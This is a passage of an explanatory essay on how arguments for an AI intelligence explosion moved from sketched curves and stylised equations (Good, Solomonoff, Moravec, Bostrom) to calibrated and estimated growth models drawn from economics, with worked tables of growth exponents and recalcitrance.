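# How arguments about AI capability growth moved from drawn curves to estimated models

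## What separates a drawn curve from an estimated model?

An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems improving AI systems. The idea dates from 1965. For about half a century, people argued for and against it with prose, sketched curves, and equations whose numbers were not based on measurements. Since about 2020, it has also become common for researchers to take their numbers from records of computing power, research effort, test scores and economic output. Both approaches can produce the same steeply rising curve, but how much belief the curve deserves depends on how it was produced.

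Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, give the current version of the idea in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. They also describe four frictions that work against the loop: ideas get harder to find, computing power and data run short, some tasks are hard to automate, and some steps, such as long training runs, take time. Whether the loop outruns these frictions depends on quantities that the original argument did not include.

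### A loop without a rate

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the argument in a single paragraph of a paper that is mostly about a theory of the brain. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
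3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The move from step 3 to step 4 needs a further argument, which the philosopher Chalmers supplied in *The Singularity* (2010). If people built the first such machine, then it is within the range of what people can design. A better designer than people can go beyond that range, and so can design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on.

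This is a feedback loop, since each round produces a more capable designer for the next. Predicting how fast capability grows also requires stating how much each round adds and how long each round takes.

The size of each gain matters. If the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving, every machine designs a better one, but none is ever as much as 22% better than the first. The length of each round matters just as much, as *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates with an example from nuclear physics. In the first man-made reactor, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. With the same multiplication and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth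 of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

Good expected the machine by 2000 but gave no rate for what would follow. Chalmers's restatement openly leaves the same gap. Each stage comes "soon after" the last, which he stipulates means within decades, though he allows that years might be reasonable. Yudkowsky thought the real open problem was the returns on reinvested intelligence. If each round yields less than the one before, the process fizzles. If returns hold roughly steady, it grows like the world economy, and if they are well above that level, it explodes. He wanted each side to write down its curve of returns and say which historical observations would refute it.

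### Three kinds of growth from one equation

The simplest way to put a rate into the loop is the equation dA/dt = kA^p, where A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p determines how strongly the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached. At p = 1, doubling A doubles the speed. At p = 2 it quadruples the speed, and at p = 0.5 it raises the speed by 41%. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats this equation as the standard starting point of recent models, though he writes the exponent as r, which much of the literature uses for something else.

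With k = 1 and a start at A = 1, successive doublings take the following times, in whatever unit of time k refers to:

| Doubling | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| From 2 to 4 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| From 4 to 8 | 1.66 | 0.69 | 0.125 |

Throughout the table, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, because A has twice as far to climb and climbs 2^p times as fast. For p = 0.5 this factor is 1.41, so the doublings lengthen. For p = 1 it is 1, so growth is exponential, with a constant percentage rate. For p = 2 it is one half, and the doubling times 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on add up to exactly 1. The solution in that case, A = 1/(1 − t), grows past any finite value before t = 1.

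Growth is superexponential if its percentage rate keeps rising. It is hyperbolic if it also reaches infinity at a finite date, as it does in this equation for any p above 1. Other equations give superexponential growth that never becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to actually become infinite. People in the field expect the equation to stop fitting before that date, perhaps after capability has risen a very long way.

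The word "accelerating" does not distinguish these cases. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that exponential growth accelerates when measured in units gained per year but not when measured as a percentage. Something that doubles every two years needs twenty years to grow a thousandfold, but if its first doubling takes two years and p is 2, it needs just under four. Thorstad thinks that claims of sustained growth of this second kind are extraordinary and need correspondingly strong evidence. One can accept that without accepting his view that the evidence is missing.

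Growth data are hardest to interpret early on, when they would be most useful. All three curves in the table start at the same height with the same slope. At t = 0.1 their values are 1.103, 1.105 and 1.111, less than 1% apart. At t = 0.2 they are 1.21, 1.22 and 1.25, and a measurement error of a few per cent would still hide the difference. By t = 0.9 they are 2.1, 2.5 and 10. A short record therefore looks much the same whether the process behind it is slowing in percentage terms, growing at a steady percentage rate or heading for a vertical line.

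Statistical tests can detect acceleration better than the eye can, though not by as much as one might hope. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculated how soon an ideal observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth when improvements arrive at random times. This observer sees every improvement and knows both the starting rate and the exact degree of acceleration to look for. With p at 1.39 and each improvement doubling capability, the observer needs about nine improvements to keep the chance of error to 5%. By then capability has risen about 500-fold, and about 9% of the originally expected time before the blow-up remains. The observer could tell sooner if improvements were smaller and more frequent. A real observer has a harder task, because they don't know the starting rate or the degree of acceleration in advance. Ord adds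 that without strong grounds for the form of the equation, returns over a finite stretch can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, however much early data there is.

### Where the numbers come from

If p cannot be read off a short record, it must come from another source, or the argument must work without it. A claim about growth can have four kinds of support, which differ mainly in the objections a critic could raise.

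An illustrative curve is a line drawn to show the claimed shape of growth without computing it from data. The best-known example is the diagram in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) of takeoff, the passage from a stated early level of AI capability to a much higher one. People still draw such curves. Ord, for example, sketches an explosion, without dates, in which exponential growth at human speed bends upward, settles into a much faster exponential and finally flattens out. Such a curve can clarify a hypothesis, but because its axes have no units, no measurement can contradict it. A critic has to challenge the accompanying reasoning or draw another curve.

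A stylised model derives the curve's shape from assumptions and takes no parameters from data. Chalmers recounts one that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. It assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and that the workers are programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one because the programs work twice as fast, the third takes six months, and the process reaches its limit after four years. This is the p = 2 column of the table above, with four years as the unit of time.

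A stylised model's assumptions are statements about the world, so a critic can check them and calculate how much an error changes the result, which isn't possible with a sketch. Solomonoff's model assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Thorstad cites a finding that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, while chips kept doubling roughly every two years, so the assumption is false. That fall means each doubling took about 14% more work than the one before. With this correction, the model's doubling times still shrink, by a factor of 0.57 each time instead of 0.5, and the limit arrives after about 4.7 years instead of four. The correction therefore delays the limit but doesn't remove it, though the model has other weak points, since chip-making also needs factories and money.

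In a calibrated model, the parameters come from outside studies or from judgement. Li and colleagues, for example, take two central values from the supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper: 1.40 for the returns to added research labour and 1.01 for the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The growth exponent is 1 plus the first value minus the second, or 1.39. They set the initial growth rate to that of a quantity that doubles every 4.5 months, and the equation reaches infinity after 16.65 months.

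The two decimal places come only from the arithmetic. Because growth accelerates from the start, the first doubling in this model takes 3.94 months. If "4.5 months" is instead read as the actual length of the first doubling, which is at least as natural, the blow-up moves to 19 months. Li and colleagues say explicitly that these figures illustrate their mathematics and are not forecasts. A better measurement of a borrowed number or a failed prediction can count against a calibrated model. A failed prediction is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the modeller can usually replace an input and keep the structure.

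An estimated model has parameters fitted to data, with a stated statistical uncertainty. Chan and colleagues rely on one by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on AI progress to estimate the returns to software research (the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once). If the returns are above 1, progress that feeds on itself accelerates. Their central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is wide. One 90% interval that Li and colleagues quote runs from 0.727 to 2.094, which includes the critical value of 1. Researchers who report such an interval are stating which results would be surprising, and new data can then fall outside it.

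Fitted curves can also be visibly wrong. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data. Li and colleagues recall that it predicted an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. Writing a month before that date, they noted that the population was still finite, and United Nations projections cited by Thorstad show it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. The forecast failed despite two millennia of data because the process that produced the data changed. It was still better science than a sketch, because it gave a specific date on which anyone could check it.

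Most models mix the last two kinds. Chan and colleagues concede that the case against a halt from diminishing returns relies on "limited data and stylized modeling assumptions". Li and colleagues, for example, start from the interval of 0.727 to 2.094, choose a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale to match it, fix the rate at which ideas get harder to find at 1.01, and keep the initial pace of 4.5 months. They calculate a 74% chance that the feedback accelerates and, if it does, a median wait of 17.3 months, with a 7% chance of more than ten years. Only the interval came from a fit to data. Someone who chose a different distribution or initial pace would get different odds from the same evidence, so it is safer to call a parameter estimated than a whole model.

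### What the curve is a curve of

Even a well-measured exponent is useful only if it applies to a defined quantity. *Intelligence* has no agreed unit, so most of the recent models use effective compute or one of its two components. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 arithmetic operations. A year later it has four times the computing power, and its researchers have found algorithms that reach the same test scores with a third of the operations. Its effective compute has grown by 4 × 3, or twelvefold, to the equivalent of 1.2 × 10^26 operations with the old algorithms. If the hardware had stayed the same, the growth would have been threefold. In a software intelligence explosion, all the growth in effective compute comes from better algorithms and data, while the stock of hardware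 stays fixed.

The measure is convenient because it lets the equations feed gains from research back in as research labour. If AI systems do the research, the amount of labour is the computing power available to run them multiplied by their efficiency, so greater efficiency directly means more labour. The measure leaves out the quality of that labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can perform from the output it gets per unit of compute on those tasks, and notes that there is no agreed way to measure how far AI research has been automated. Ord goes further and calls the usual model an efficiency explosion. He thinks even unlimited effective compute might leave a system weak in fields that have no clean procedure for scoring answers.

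Three questions apply to every model in this field, however much data it uses. Has estimation changed what a reasonable person should believe about an intelligence explosion, or has it mainly let people state their existing beliefs more precisely? What did the modellers have to assume before they could estimate the exponent from data? Where does the conclusion still depend on a shape or scale that somebody chose, as it did when the only evidence was a drawn curve?

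## What did the early diagrams and equations assert?

The early works on the intelligence explosion contained more mathematics than their reputation suggests. Some had differential equations whose solutions reached infinity on a date that could be calculated, and some used real data. None measured how much harder it gets to improve AI as AI improves, although the outcome depended on it.

### Equations that reach infinity

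Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, asked what happens when a community of computer scientists can buy new members in the form of machines. He wrote c for the size of the community, x for the computing power that a dollar buys, and R for the rate of spending. Both c and x start at 1. Chalmers and Ord both retell the model as a series in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, but that series isn't in the original.

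dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

By the first equation, the community grows by as much machine labour as the money buys. By the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers, human and artificial. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone halves the price every four years, which makes A equal to ln 2 / 4, or 0.173. Once there are as many artificial researchers as human ones, the halving time falls to two years. Eliminating x leaves a single equation:

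dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, the squared term is much larger than the others, so the growth exponent p is effectively 2 and c reaches infinity for any positive R. Solomonoff calculated that this would take 4.62 years if a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. It would take 11.11 years if the spending buys a tenth of that, and 21.51 years if it buys a hundredth. Cutting the budget by 99% therefore makes the wait less than five times as long. Spending has such a limited effect because, in the second equation, each improvement is no harder for researchers than the last.

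To get a calendar date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, his stand-in for the computer science community, would have cost 100 billion dollars then and about 100 million in 2025. In his middle case, spending is ten million dollars a year from 2025, and the equations reach infinity in about 2036. The paper's model is therefore roughly calibrated, although the version people retell is stylised. In an afterthought, he wrote that his hardware estimate might be three to ten times too low, and that his estimate of the machine size needed to match the community might be too high by at least as much. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and claimed only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. He admitted that he had only "a faith based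 on performance of the past" that technologies not yet invented would keep making computing cheaper.

The roboticist Hans Moravec left money out of his model. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he set out to formalise an essay by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the word "singularity" for such a transition. Moravec wrote W for "world knowledge" and V for computer speed, and assumed that V = exp(W), so each equal addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor.

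If a fixed number of people do all the research, knowledge grows steadily. Then W = t and V = exp(t), which is the familiar exponential improvement of computers. If computers do the research, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, so dW/dt = V. The rest takes two lines:

dV/dt = exp(W) × dW/dt = V × V = V²

V = 1/(1 − t), if V = 1 at t = 0

This is again growth with p = 2. Moravec chose t = 0 as the time when speed becomes infinite and wrote V = −1/t, which is the same curve. He thought it most realistic to let both people and computers contribute, with dW/dt = 1 + V. Speed then follows the ordinary exponential for a long time but still becomes infinite in finite time.

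Moravec then called his first assumption, V = exp(W), "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching through a larger stock of it takes more computation. He tried weaker links between speed and knowledge, but with V = exp(√W), or even the exponential of the fourth root of W, knowledge still becomes infinite in a finite time, only later. If computers do all the research and W starts at zero, this happens after 1 unit of time in the original model, after 2 with the square root and after 24 with the fourth root. Growth slows to an exponential only when speed is merely proportional to knowledge. If the power of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge, total power grows as W², and the infinity returns.

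Moravec was surprised that any power of W above 1 is enough. But his model is purely stylised and W has no unit, so nobody could check whether the world's computers lie above or below that threshold.

### Charts of history

The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his best-known charts on data. Using logarithmic axes, some show how much computing power a fixed sum of money buys, and others show the time between major events in the history of life and technology. On a chart of computing power against time, steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and an upward bend means that the percentage growth rate is rising. The charts of events caused more trouble than the charts of computing power, which at least plot a quantity with a unit.

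Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, recounts the dispute between the physicist Theodore Modis and Kurzweil. Modis had collected evolutionary turning points from various sources and estimated how much complexity each one added. An S-shaped curve fit best, with the present about halfway up, which implied that change should soon begin to slow. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major shifts doubles every decade. Modis replied by attacking Kurzweil's methods, the independence of the data, and the assumption that technological growth is accelerating.

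The main problem is the choice of points, because somebody has to decide what counts as a major event, and people remember more of the recent past. Suppose a historian lists ten events from between 10 and 100 million years ago, ten from between 1 and 10 million, and so on down to ten from between 10 and 100 years ago. The typical gap between events then shrinks tenfold at each stage. When both axes are logarithmic, the gaps fall along a straight line and approach zero at the present day. A historian who chose events the same way in 1500 would have drawn the same line, with the gaps approaching zero in 1500.

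Other people who fitted curves to lists of this kind got dates that depended on what they listed. Sandberg mentions Gerald Hawkins's equation for the "mindsteps" of human history, which is based on five data points and converges on 2053. D. J. LePoire sorted discoveries in physics into stages and found that progress in the field was fastest around 1925. Such works contain data, but they fall short of an estimated model because the choice of points adds uncertainty that error bars on the fitted line cannot capture.

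Data did not settle the form of Kurzweil's equations either. In his basic model, knowledge speeds up technology and technology adds to knowledge, which gives exponential growth. He then let the resources for computation grow exponentially as well, so that the growth rate also rises exponentially. Sandberg asks why those resources should follow a fixed schedule when knowledge presumably helps to produce them. If knowledge increased them at all, the equations would generally reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil considered faster forms of growth in an exchange with Moravec and Vinge, and tentatively ruled them out because infinite information seemed too unlikely.

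Some economists chose their equations the same way. Sandberg quotes Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who considered a model of knowledge growth plausible only if knowledge never becomes infinite in finite time. Sandberg objects that an equation can fit the present and the near future well and fail only near the point where it becomes infinite. Rejecting the equation for its behaviour there means deciding the shape of the curve before looking at the data.

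### Which past record is the right guide?

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length, mostly in blog posts, about whether a single AI project could rapidly outpace the rest of the world. Much of their disagreement was about which period of history to base expectations on.

Hanson's evidence was the history of the world economy. Ten years earlier he had fitted estimates of world output over the past two million years and found that a few exponential eras described them better than a hyperbola did. Sandberg gives the doubling times as 224,000 years for hunting, 909 for farming and 6.3 for industry. Growth sped up by a factor of 246 at the first change of era and 144 at the second. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between 9 and 16 days. Growth would still be exponential, and the projection rests on only two jumps. Hanson's fit comes closer to an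 estimated model than anything else in this early literature, but it estimates economic growth and has no term for AI research.

Yudkowsky later described a view that he attributed to Hanson, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. In this view, the world economy is already full of clever agents who make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds, and it has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. Replacing biological agents with computers would give no reason to expect a different pattern of growth. One AI would also contribute little compared with seven billion people, so for a long time AI would improve mainly through the work of the wider economy.

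Yudkowsky based his own argument on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that each gain in intelligence was not far harder than the last. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". He also thought that the economic record understates what AI could do, because people have never reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in bigger brains or faster neurons, and an AI could.

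Neither the economic record nor the evolutionary record contains the whole feedback loop. The economy reinvests its gains, but the brains doing the work have stayed much the same. Evolution produced better brains, but earlier species did not design them. Yudkowsky is right that the economic record leaves out the most important step, and the evolutionary record can't fill that gap because natural selection searches very differently from an engineer. Sandberg thinks long-run historical data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion, since they describe a process that is already under way.

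### One equation for every curve

Bostrom's takeoff diagram in *Superintelligence* plots the capability of the most advanced AI system against time. Takeoff begins at the "human baseline", the ability of a representative adult, and ends at "strong superintelligence", which is far above the combined ability of humanity. A line between these two levels marks that combined ability. The "crossover" occurs at some point during takeoff, after which the system does most of the work of improving itself.

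Bostrom drew the curve to separate two questions, when takeoff starts and how steep it is. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. In *Superintelligence 6* (2014), the host of an online reading group on the book took the shape of the curve to be an example and not a prediction. That seems fair to the diagram. But Bostrom did make a prediction in the text, that a takeoff, if one occurs, will probably be explosive. He based it on an equation:

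rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Bostrom conceded that the equation is only qualitative until somebody specifies how to quantify its terms. In *What is optimization power, formally?*, a reader who had searched the book for a definition of optimisation power complained of finding only this equation, which defines one vague term using two others. The vagueness would matter less if anybody had measured effort and progress for a real system, because dividing effort by progress would then give recalcitrance. Bostrom noted that recalcitrance could be calculated this way but did not calculate it.

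Without such a measurement, the equation can produce almost any curve. Suppose the system has passed the crossover, so that optimisation power equals its intelligence, I. Let I and recalcitrance, R, both start at 1. The table shows I over time if R climbs without limit as I approaches 10, if R stays constant, and if R falls as I rises.

| Time | R = 9/(10 − I) | R = 1 | R = 1/I |
|---|---|---|---|
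| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 5 | 9.7 | 148 | – |

All three columns have the same feedback, starting value and initial slope. Intelligence levels off at ten times its starting value in the first column and reaches infinity at t = 1 in the last. The difference comes entirely from the recalcitrance, which nobody had measured.

Bostrom's argument therefore depended mainly on his case for low recalcitrance, which he made with examples. Researchers might be missing only one key insight. A system with the reading comprehension of a ten-year-old but the speed of a machine could read the Library of Congress in a few weeks. A million dollars could buy thousands of times as much hardware for a program that runs on a personal computer. He admitted that the difficulty of improving the algorithms themselves was hard to predict.

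The host of the reading group was unconvinced, arguing that extra text and extra hardware are one-off gains that developers would probably have used up on the way to human level. A system that can read very fast would presumably have read most of the internet while it was learning to read. The later history of AI supports the host on this point, because developers trained large language models on vast amounts of internet text long before the models could match people in most kinds of work.

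The host also rewrote Bostrom's argument as ten numbered steps, several of which the chapter never states. One is that recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence, which assumes away the first column of the table. The step the host considers most controversial is that fast progress before the crossover either becomes explosive by itself or soon brings the crossover about. A worked example shows how far off a crossover can be. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they would save 0.05% of their time. The next improvement would then come 1.0005 times as fast, a feedback effect far too small to notice.

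The same notes contain a small attempt to test the equation against data. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, so optimisation power should have risen too. The host found surprisingly little relationship between the funding and several measures of technical progress, some of which followed an almost straight line throughout the surge. This suggests that the numerator of Bostrom's equation was as poorly understood as the denominator, though the evidence is weak because it covers one technology and public funding is only part of the total effort.

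### An argument that recalcitrance is high

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, accepted the equation and argued about recalcitrance. He assumed that optimisation power rises linearly with intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises linearly with intelligence, the two increases cancel in the long run and intelligence grows by a fixed amount per year. With the table's starting values, intelligence at time 5 would then be 6, compared with 148 if recalcitrance were constant.

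Bostrom did consider the possibility of recalcitrance rising with intelligence, though Benthall wrote that he never mentions it. For example, he expected it to rise again in brain emulations once programmers had removed the most glaring inefficiencies. He also argued that takeoff can be fast even with moderately rising recalcitrance if optimisation power grows quickly enough.

The two positions are easy to compare if optimisation power grows as I^m and recalcitrance as I^n, because the growth exponent is then p = m − n. Benthall's straight lines amount to m = 1 and n = 1 in the long run, so p = 0. But if better AI means both better researchers and more of them, as in Moravec's model with W², m could be 2. Growth would then be exponential if n stayed at 1, and would reach infinity in finite time if n were 0.5. Benthall's conclusion therefore depends on the values he chose for m and n, neither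 of which he measured.

He did try to show why recalcitrance should be high for one essential skill, prediction. His ideal predictor starts with prior beliefs and updates them on data by the rules of probability. It can improve in four ways:

- It can calculate more accurately, but no update is better than a perfect one.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could have better prior beliefs, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without data.
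- It can get better data, but only by interacting with the world.

Benthall concluded that purely algorithmic self-improvement soon reaches a limit, and that a system needs hardware and data from outside to predict better. But a limit slows growth only as the system gets near it, and he didn't estimate how far below perfect calculation a human-level AI would start. If the gap were a factor of a million, an enormous intelligence explosion could happen first. His point about data is stronger. A system can't learn the result of an experiment that nobody has run by reasoning alone, and Chan and colleagues still count the supply of data among the frictions that could halt the self-improvement loop. Benthall did not regard his argument as decisive.

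### Calls for a curve that history could refute

Before Bostrom's book came out, Sandberg had surveyed more than a dozen models of accelerating growth. The survey's most solid finding is that even slightly increasing returns can make growth radical. This is a property of the equations and doesn't show whether AI research has increasing returns. Sandberg also reported "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". The models of Solomonoff and Moravec don't quite fill this gap, since their artificial researchers become faster or more numerous but never cleverer. Sandberg thought that modeling cleverer ones would require understanding superhuman minds in general, or at least finding a way to bound their abilities and growth rates.

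Yudkowsky took up this complaint in 2013, when he called for curves of returns that could be refuted. On the most pessimistic of the curves he contrasted, useful output rises only with the logarithm of the work that goes in. If 1,000 units of work return 6.908 units (the natural logarithm of 1,000), adding that return to the original work raises the next return only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Yudkowsky hoped that history could rule out some of the curves, though he did not think anyone could work out the date of an explosion this way.

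The data would have to be a historical record of something people had counted. One modest project that the reading group's host proposed in 2014 was to find out how much the output of computer science changes when the number of researchers increases.

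## When do models of economic growth produce an explosion?

Economists had already studied how the supply of new ideas depends on the number of people looking for them, which writers on AI had not measured. In their models, growth explodes if output can be used to increase everything that produces it, including the number of workers and researchers. For most of history it could, because more food meant more people. Whether AI could restore this feedback depends partly on how much the tasks that only people can do would hold back the rest.

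### Population and the long record

*Population Growth and Technological Change*, by the economist Michael Kremer (1993), describes a loop between people and technology. More people have more ideas, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population. Better technology gets more food from the same land, and before modern times the population then grew until most people were again living near subsistence. Population therefore keeps pace with technology, and its percentage growth rate is also proportional to its size. This means population follows the equation dA/dt = kA^p with p = 2, which gives a hyperbola. Ord recounts that estimates of population over the last million years roughly follow this pattern.

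Kremer also had evidence that doesn't depend on fitting a curve. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the rest of the world. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology. When Europeans reached these places, Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. The sample is small, but the order matches the theory's prediction.

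The pattern broke down in the twentieth century. In the 1960s the world population was about three billion and growing by about 2% a year. By Kremer's rule, a population of eight billion should grow by more than 5% a year, but the actual rate is below 1%. People had fewer children as they got richer (the demographic transition), so extra output no longer produced extra people. This is also why von Foerster's hyperbola failed.

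In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a similar curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. His model includes random shocks, so it gives a range of possible futures and their probabilities. The median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman did not expect this to happen, and took the infinity as a sign that the equation leaves something out. Recent growth was also slower than the model would have predicted from the earlier data.

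There are other reasons to distrust the date. Most of the ancient figures are rough reconstructions, and *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) acknowledges reasonable debate over how reliable they are and how well gradual acceleration fits them. Hanson had instead fitted a few eras of exponential growth to a similar record. More importantly, the data mostly describe a period when higher output led to larger populations. Roodman's main equation has output as its only variable, so it can't represent the end of that relationship.

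Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, made the projection conditional on AI that could replace workers. World output accelerated over 10,000 years, but output per person in the leading economies has since grown at a constant rate for 150 years, which looks like strong evidence against an explosion. Davidson argues that labour, capital and technology all used to grow as output grew, until the demographic transition, after which labour no longer did. AI that could replace workers would let labour grow with output again. He defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, which would double it in under three years. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively gave this a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

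### Why a fixed number of researchers gives slowing growth

Kremer's rule assumes that ideas stay equally easy to find. Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, dropped this assumption. His equation, in the notation that recent work on AI uses, is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ sets their basic productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers working at once to make progress twice as fast, because many of them get in each other's way or discover the same things. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers improves technology by a constant percentage each year, but if β is positive, that percentage falls as technology advances.

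With L fixed, the growth exponent p is 1 − β, so each doubling of technology takes 2^β times as long as the last. That is twice as long at β = 1, where technology rises by the same absolute amount every year, and eight times as long at β = 3. To keep technology growing at a steady percentage rate, the number of researchers has to grow. If it grows by n per cent a year, technology's growth rate settles at λn/β per cent a year. In Jones's account, steady growth was possible because the population, and with it the number of researchers, grew exponentially.

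In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues tested whether β is positive. They compared research effort with the progress it produced, both for the United States as a whole and for particular products such as computer chips and crops. For the whole economy, they found that research productivity had halved about every 13 years and had fallen by a factor of about 41 since the 1930s. Growth continued because research effort rose more than twentyfold over the same period.

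Erdil and Besiroglu take from this work a value of about 0.32 for λ/β in the US economy. Ignoring duplication (λ = 1) gives a β of about 3.1, so each doubling of technology requires more than eight times as much research as the last. For computer chips, each doubling took only about 14% more work than the last, which makes β about 0.19 and λ/β about 5. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but a model that applies the economy-wide figure to computing, or the chip figure to the whole economy, will have λ/β wrong by a factor of about 16.

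If AI does the research, L rises with the efficiency of the software instead of staying fixed. Ord shows that with constant computing power, the growth exponent becomes 1 + λ − β, so software progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Jones wrote his equation to explain why growth doesn't accelerate, but it became the usual starting point for models of an intelligence explosion.

### What happens when output can buy workers

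For the whole economy, the condition is easier to meet, because output can go toward more physical inputs as well as better technology. Suppose doubling all physical inputs, including AI workers, multiplies output by 2^d at a given level of technology. If d is 1, a second identical set of factories and workers produces as much as the first. In the long run, doubling research resources also multiplies technology by 2^(λ/β). Doubling both physical inputs and research resources therefore multiplies output by 2^(d + λ/β), and growth is hyperbolic if d + λ/β is above 1.

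With λ/β at 0.32, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that d only has to exceed 0.68 for growth to explode. At d = 1, doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2.5, and the larger output can buy more inputs. Growth can therefore explode even if ideas are getting much harder to find. The calculation assumes that AI can replace workers throughout the economy and that investment can expand every important input. If land or energy can't grow with the rest, d will be lower.

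Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument requires no technological progress. They assume that an AI worker uses as much computation as a human brain, which they put at 10^15 operations per second, the best guess in a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith. At 2023 prices, such a worker would need about $15,000 of hardware and electricity. If AI workers could do what people do and the economy invested a fifth of its output, the rapid growth in the number of AI workers alone would raise output by 30% a year.

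This result is much less secure than the first, because the estimate for the brain could easily be ten times too low. At 10^16 operations per second, the economy would have to invest all of its output, by the same formula. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case at 2023 prices, though they expect hardware prices to keep halving about every two and a half years. They also leave out the cost of robots and the effect of so much demand on the price of chips.

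### How the scarcest task limits the rest

AI might replace people in many tasks but not all. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, 2019) models this by dividing production into many tasks, which automation moves from people to machines. It treats research the same way, so progress depends on both human and machine work instead of human work alone. In the model, fully automating both goods production and research can produce an explosion. If automation is only partial, the result depends on how well the automated tasks can substitute for the ones people still do.

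The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms replace one input with another when their relative prices change. If σ is 0.5 and one input becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, firms use about 5% more of it relative to the other, so they spend a smaller share of their money on the cheaper input. If σ is above 1, they spend a larger share on it.

Take two tasks that start at an output of 1 each and account for equal shares of cost. People do the first, and its output stays at 1. Machines take over the second and do more and more of it. Total output, which also starts at 1, then changes as follows:

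| Output of the machine task | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

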